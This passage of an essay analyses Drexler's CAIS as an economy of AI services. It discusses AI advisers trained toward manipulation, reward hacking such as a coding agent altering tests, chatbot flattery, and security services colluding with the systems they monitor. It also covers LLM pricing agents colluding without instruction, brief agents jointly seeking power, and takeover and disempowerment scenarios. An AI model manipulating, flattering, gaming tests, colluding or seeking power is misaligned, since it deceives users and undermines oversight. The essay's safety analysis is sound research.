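Suppose a million households each want ten packets of coffee a year, and each household's AI buys one too many or one too few at random. The errors mostly cancel out, so total demand is off by about 1,000 packets in 10 million. If every AI instead buys one too many, demand is 10% too high and coffee becomes more expensive for everyone. Shared errors are more likely if most buying agents run on a few general models, which economies of scope would encourage. A third party that learned to manipulate one of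 these models could also influence the purchases of everyone who uses it at once.

An AI agent's ability to search widely doesn't always make up for an imperfect understanding of the person it represents. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by the economist Annie Liang in which AI "clones" look for partners on people's behalf. The clones can search an infinite population, but they represent those people with small errors. When enough characteristics matter, people do better by meeting just two candidates in person.

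Mistaken purchases by AI can also help consumers. In another model that Hadfield and Koh discuss, these mistakes change demand in a way that lowers prices, and consumers can gain more from the lower prices than they lose from the mistakes. A mistake therefore hurts the AI's client if prices stay the same, but the effect on consumers as a whole depends on how sellers respond.

Hadshar and TJ assume that people are the final consumers, even if many AI services trade with one another along the way. A model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes shows how reinvestment could make this assumption fail. In their model, machines can make either goods for people or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they wear out, and buyers cannot reliably tell them from the others. The mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI and human consumption falls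 to zero. This result is a warning about a particular market failure, not a forecast, because it depends on buyers being unable to identify the mutants.

### Services that please and harm

Sellers may manipulate even people who make every choice unaided into choosing badly. Hadshar and TJ compare this manipulation with what Drexler calls "seductive and addictive" services. His examples are games that AI makes more addictive, feeds that surround people with agreeable opinions, and messages optimised for appeal regardless of truth. Customers may welcome services that leave them worse off, so their satisfaction is poor evidence of quality.

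Drexler analyses the incentive using the example of an AI adviser that developers train to produce good results in the world. The adviser's score is the value of its plan multiplied by the probability that the client follows it. An honestly presented plan worth 100 that the client has a 40% chance of following scores 40. A plan worth 80, presented so persuasively that the chance rises to 90%, scores 72, so training would favour persuasion. If developers instead score each plan by its value assuming the client follows it, the honest plan scores 100 and the persuasive one 80, and the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client.

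This removes the incentive only if developers can measure a plan's value without relying on the client's opinion, which an adviser could also influence. Developers also need a reason to train advisers this way. Drexler expected that, without effective counter-pressure, competition would often favour systems that manipulate people, as it already did in 2019.

Hadshar and TJ write that seductive services roughly correspond to reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a coding agent might alter the tests instead of fixing the program. The two are alike in that purchases and viewing time are imperfect measures of what is good for people, just as passing tests is an imperfect measure of working code. The likeness is closest when a chatbot trained on users' ratings learns to flatter them because flattery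 earns higher ratings.

But a company that sells an addictive game may have a system that maximises playing time, as its developers intended, and harms the player. Reward hacking usually harms the developer, who therefore has a reason to correct it, whereas correcting the game would reduce the company's income. Here it is more useful to speak of principals and agents than of consumers and producers, because those terms direct attention to whether the system works for the player or for the company.

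## Risks and safeguards in an economy of AI services

A factory that pollutes a river can profit while other people bear the harm. Economists call costs that fall on outsiders externalities, and governments regulate to limit them. Hadshar and TJ give this role in CAIS to security services, which are AI systems that validate, monitor and audit other AI systems. They compare misaligned AI systems, which pursue something other than what people want, to misbehaving companies, and a network of security services to the government.

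Drexler wants the monitoring systems to be about as capable as the systems they watch. During development, they would look for goals and mechanisms that could lead a system to make harmful plans. After deployment, they would check the system's plans and actions, then warn people or intervene.

The comparison with government leaves out legal authority. A developer who buys audits can choose a lenient auditor, while a factory owner can't turn away a safety inspector for being too strict. Security services could do the inspections, but someone with legal power would still have to require them and act on the results.

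### Reading the links between services

Hadshar and TJ suggest that an economy of services might be easier to understand than a single agent. They expect it to be somewhat modular, with separable parts and identifiable connections between them. Each part might be opaque, but people could inspect what passes between the parts, much as an accountant learns about a company from its invoices.

Dividing an AI system into services makes it easier to interpret only if people can read the connections between the services. Hadshar and TJ give two reasons why they might be able to. Engineers could design the connections to be readable, or the "natural abstraction hypothesis" could be true. This hypothesis says that different learners tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts, so an AI system's concepts would resemble human ones. If neither holds, they write, CAIS may not be much easier to interpret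 than one large agent.

Even when connections are readable, there can be too many for people to check. Someone who read one message a minute, eight hours a day, would need more than 15 years to read the 2.7 million messages from the Navier–Stokes search. Other AI systems would have to do most of the reading, so the benefit of modularity depends on trustworthy security services.

### Four criticisms of CAIS

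TJ discussed CAIS with AI alignment researchers in 2019 and 2020, and in 2023 sorted the criticisms they had heard into four kinds:

1. AI services will eventually form an agent, because they collude, because one power-seeking service comes to dominate, or through some other structure.
2. Making CAIS safe will require aligning agents anyway, because CAIS only moves the hard part of the problem into the security services or the services that do AI research.
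3. Agents can solve useful problems that no achievable collection of services can, so there will always be a commercial reason to build them.
4. With enough data, computing power and model size, integrated agents outperform collections of services.

The last two criticisms are about whether services can compete, which depends largely on economies of scope and coordination costs. The other two would matter even if services won.

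TJ points out that AI services could merge into an agent without the hard part of alignment shifting from the services to the agent. If developers find bounded services easy to control and the services later combine into an agent, that agent might be aligned because of how developers built its parts. Starting with services would then have been a good way to align it. The hard part could also shift to aligning an agent without the services merging. If only an agent with broad goals can monitor advanced AI, developers would have to align that agent, but the services as a whole might never act as a single agent.

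The two problems are logically independent but could easily occur together. A security service needs access to the systems it monitors and the power to stop them. A misaligned one would therefore be unusually well placed to dominate them.

In a forum comment in December 2022, TJ described how agents that each exist only briefly could trade with one another and together seek power over the long term, even if none of them would do so alone. In human markets, an elderly farmer may plant an orchard that will take decades to mature, because a buyer will pay for the future harvests. Similarly, limiting how long each AI service runs would not prevent long-term power-seeking, because a service with a one-day task could still benefit from gaining control of computing power if later services would pay for it.

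Drexler accepts that a system of services would show some of the tendencies people fear in a single agent. Useful services avoid deletion, successful ones acquire resources, and competition improves the technology. He calls these tendencies "tropisms", the biological term for movements such as a plant's growth towards light, and observes that the global economy already has them. In his view, treating them as the will of a superintelligence would be like attributing a will to an ecosystem. He is right that the two are different, but an economy can still cause serious harm without having a will, for example by depleting fish stocks.

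### Would AI systems collude?

Security services are of little use if they collude with the systems they are supposed to watch. Drexler argues that developers can easily prevent this. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is much harder among many actors with different histories and aims, who make one decision each and can't observe most of the others' decisions.

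Developers already have practical reasons to create conditions that hinder collusion. To get a good answer to a difficult question, they can ask several different systems for proposals and have other systems criticise the proposals. They can use a fresh copy of each system for every question, with no memory of earlier questions, and give it only the information it needs. Any one of the critics could then expose a deceptive proposal.

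Drexler also considers a worst case in which superintelligent systems deduce each other's existence and coordinate without communicating. He argues that systems this clever would also deduce that some of the others were different from them and had the job of catching them, which would make collusion too risky.

Experiments with pricing algorithms provide evidence on coordination without communication. Sellers can keep prices high without an agreement if they expect retaliation for undercutting each other. Suppose two sellers each earn 10 a month at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 15 for one month, but the other retaliates and both earn 6 a month from then on. The undercutter gains 5 once but loses 4 in every later month. Each seller therefore does best to keep its price high if it values a given profit next month at more than five-ninths of the same profit this month.

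Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that pricing algorithms can learn to collude on their own. The algorithms used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action brings the highest reward in each situation. In simulated markets, they kept prices high by punishing price cuts with a period of low prices and then gradually returning to cooperation.

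*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most experiments use Q-learning, although there is no evidence that it is especially common in business. It also warns against treating every high price as collusion. But Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found similar rewards and punishments with a newer learning method.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested language models, which need no special training to set prices. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each received both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and wrote notes to use in the next round. The researchers instructed the agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion.

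The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level. One set mentioned that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor. The other only repeated the importance of profit, and led to higher prices and profits close to a monopolist's. The results held with the newer GPT-5.2.

Fish and colleagues then replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and those agents set substantially higher prices. The notes therefore influenced the agents' pricing, which is encouraging for anyone hoping to monitor AI services by reading what they write. However, a regulator who read only the original instructions would have had no warning of the high prices.

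Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to testing Drexler's conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. They varied the number of sellers and the differences between them, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two similar agents | 22% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |
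| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Two agents, one of them short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |

These results largely support Drexler. Collusion weakened when the agents had different information or time horizons, and it did not last with five sellers. But three sellers charged more than two did, and differences in model size hardly mattered, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed. Fish and colleagues also found high prices when firms used different kinds of pricing agent, so diversity does not always prevent collusion.

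Some evidence also comes from real markets. Keppo and colleagues cite research in which profit margins rose only where all local competitors had adopted algorithmic pricing.

Drexler's argument about collusion works better for a panel of AI advisers than for a market. Developers can erase an adviser's memory and hide the other advisers' answers from it. A business has to show customers its prices and usually competes with the same rivals for years, and both conditions make collusion easier. Economies of scope add to the problem if most services run on a few similar foundation models.

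The pricing experiments show that AI systems can cooperate against outsiders' interests without communicating. They don't show that an AI monitor would help a misaligned system fool people, because the pricing agents did not deceive their owners, who had asked for profit and got it.

### Harm without a rogue agent

In 2021 Andrew Critch told a story about a "production web", in which companies adopt AI management software because it makes them more profitable. The most automated companies negotiate and deliver fastest, so they trade more and more with one another, until people can no longer follow what they do. Each company keeps maximising production, and eventually they use up or destroy things that people need but machines do not, such as drinking water and breathable air. Humanity dies out without any single AI system having to seize power or disobey its owner.

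Hadshar and TJ think Critch and Drexler had similar worlds in mind but different purposes. Critch was looking for ways AI could go wrong, whereas Drexler was exploring how people could design it. If Hadshar and TJ are right, organising AI as an economy does not by itself make it safe. Drexler would probably agree, since he warns of "enormous risks" if autonomous corporations apply broad understanding of the world to unconstrained profit-making.

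In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) show how a competitive market could stop serving people even if it began by serving them perfectly. In their model, machines can make either goods for people or more machines. Suppose each machine produces three units of output. An efficient machine uses one to replace itself and leaves two for people. A "mutant" with slightly different software uses 1.01 to make machines like itself and leaves 1.99. If nothing stops the mutants, their number relative to ordinary machines doubles about every 70 generations.

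If buyers can tell exactly what each machine's software will do, mutants sell for less, so firms use fewer of them and they disappear. But if buyers can measure performance only imperfectly, small mutations are hard to detect. Smaller mutations have less of an advantage and spread more slowly, but the market's ability to stop them falls even faster than that advantage.

Suppose a mutation of size m has an advantage of m in copying itself, and the market's correction is 50m². The market stops a 10% mutation, because the correction of 0.5 is greater than the advantage of 0.1, but a 1% mutation spreads, because the correction is only 0.005 and the advantage is 0.01. Better monitoring would raise the 50, but a small enough mutation would still spread. Ely and Szentes prove that even the slightest lack of transparency makes the end of human consumption the only stable outcome.

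The model has no regulator, but a government could see total consumption falling and tax the production of machines without identifying any mutants. The result is therefore best read as a reason not to rely on prices alone, even with excellent monitoring of individual products.

### Kulveit's two challenges to the analogy

Kulveit, whom Hadshar and TJ thank in their post, later argued that an economy might stop serving people because it no longer needed them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to culture and governments as well as the economy. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because the systems depend on them. Employers have to offer wages that workers will accept, companies have to please customers who spend those wages, and governments need people to pay taxes and carry out orders.

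If AI takes over the work, this second kind of influence weakens, and voting and consumer choice may weaken too. Losing influence in one area can also lead to losing it in another, for example if companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to change the law.

This threatens the starting point of Hadshar and TJ's analogy, that the economy serves human needs to some extent. They treat this as a fact about economies, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that it depends partly on a condition that AI may remove. The merging of AI with the economy, which Hadshar and TJ consider likely either way, could remove that condition.

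*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual disempowerment, points out that such scenarios assume AI technology keeps advancing without interruption while people slowly lose power. This assumption may be wrong, because people who were losing their jobs and influence would still have votes for some time and could use them to slow the technology down. They might not do so early enough, since many would also be enjoying cheaper goods and better services.

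Kulveit also challenges the last step of the analogy, which uses existing economic knowledge to reason about advanced AI. In a later essay, Kulveit argues that much of this knowledge depends on assumptions so ordinary that economists rarely state them: only people consume, people's preferences are fairly stable, governments protect property, and the separate participants in a market can be counted. Advanced AI could make all of these assumptions false. AI systems might own things and spend money on their own goals. They might also be able to change adults' preferences as easily as parents change a five-year-old's.

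One of Kulveit's examples is comparative advantage, the principle that trade can benefit both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Economists sometimes use it to argue that people will keep worthwhile jobs, but the argument may not hold when AI workers can be copied. An excellent lawyer who types quickly still hires a typist, because typing would take time away from legal work. An AI lawyer's owner can instead run another copy to do the typing. A human typist could then charge no more than the cost of running that copy, which might be far too little to live on.

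Kulveit also calculates that if an analysis depends on ten assumptions, each with a 60% chance of being right, all ten hold in only 0.6% of cases. The 60% is only an illustration, and the calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but the result is still a good reason to check an analysis's assumptions before trusting its mathematics.

Some readers wanted clearer examples of conclusions that fail. One argued that forecasts of explosive growth, or of a falling share of income for workers, seem to hold even if AI systems consume goods and influence preferences. Kulveit replied that the essay was not meant to critique individual papers.

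Another reader disputed Kulveit's suggestion that AI could make trade almost frictionless, and expected costs to rise because fraud would become easier. The reader cited a simulation of competing vending businesses run by AI agents, in which Claude Opus 4.6 gave scammers' contact details to other agents that asked for good suppliers. If AI services can't trust one another, they will have to spend more on checking, and dividing work between them will be harder.

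### Rules for markets of AI agents

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) propose rules for markets in which AI agents trade with one another. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, they call a set of these markets a "sandbox economy". People can design such an economy or let it emerge, and its boundary with the human economy can be more or less permeable. The researchers expect it to emerge by accident and have a highly permeable boundary unless people change course.

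They compare the danger with the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. A permeable boundary would let a similar crash among AI agents spread to ordinary businesses. They also worry about inequality, because early studies suggest that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users.

Three months later, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) built on Drexler's model with a more detailed plan in *Distributional AGI Safety*. They think general intelligence may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, perhaps without anyone noticing right away. They therefore want overseers to watch for tightly connected clusters in the network and for groups of agents that regularly solve problems no member can solve alone. This would be a practical way to look for the merging of services that TJ's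 first group of critics expected.

Their plan has four layers of defence: the design of the market, minimum safety standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. Several of the market rules resemble those for banks and stock exchanges:

- Every agent has an identity that nobody can forge and that links it to a legal owner.
- An agent has to deposit money before it takes on high-risk work, and loses the money if it acts maliciously or negligently.
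- Automatic "circuit breakers" slow down or halt trading when activity becomes dangerous.
- Overseers search transaction records for signs of price-fixing.
- Agents pay taxes on the harm they cause to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a higher fee than one that adds new information.

Tomašev and colleagues argue that a market of agents may be easier to govern than one powerful system, because regulators can observe transactions more easily than a system's internal reasoning. This resembles Hadshar and TJ's hope for modularity, and it also requires someone to understand what the agents exchange.

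The plan is still open to the criticism that CAIS moves the hard part of alignment into the security services. AI overseers would decide whether an agent loses its deposit, and AI judges would decide whether it has fulfilled a complicated contract. The researchers acknowledge that these judges would need protection from manipulation, and that human checks may fail if a highly capable system overwhelms or manipulates the people doing them.

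Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of four layers misses 10% of dangerous actions, only 0.01% get past all four when the failures are independent, but 10% do when all four miss the same actions. Monitors and judges that run on the same foundation model as the agents they check could well share their blind spots.

Competition also works against the plan, because safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful agents charge more, but customers will pay extra only if the danger is to themselves. Competition also discourages companies from isolating the agents' market from the rest of the economy. An agent earns money by affecting the outside world, so a company that cuts its agents off loses business to rivals that do not. The risk of a crash remains as long as those rivals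 stay connected.
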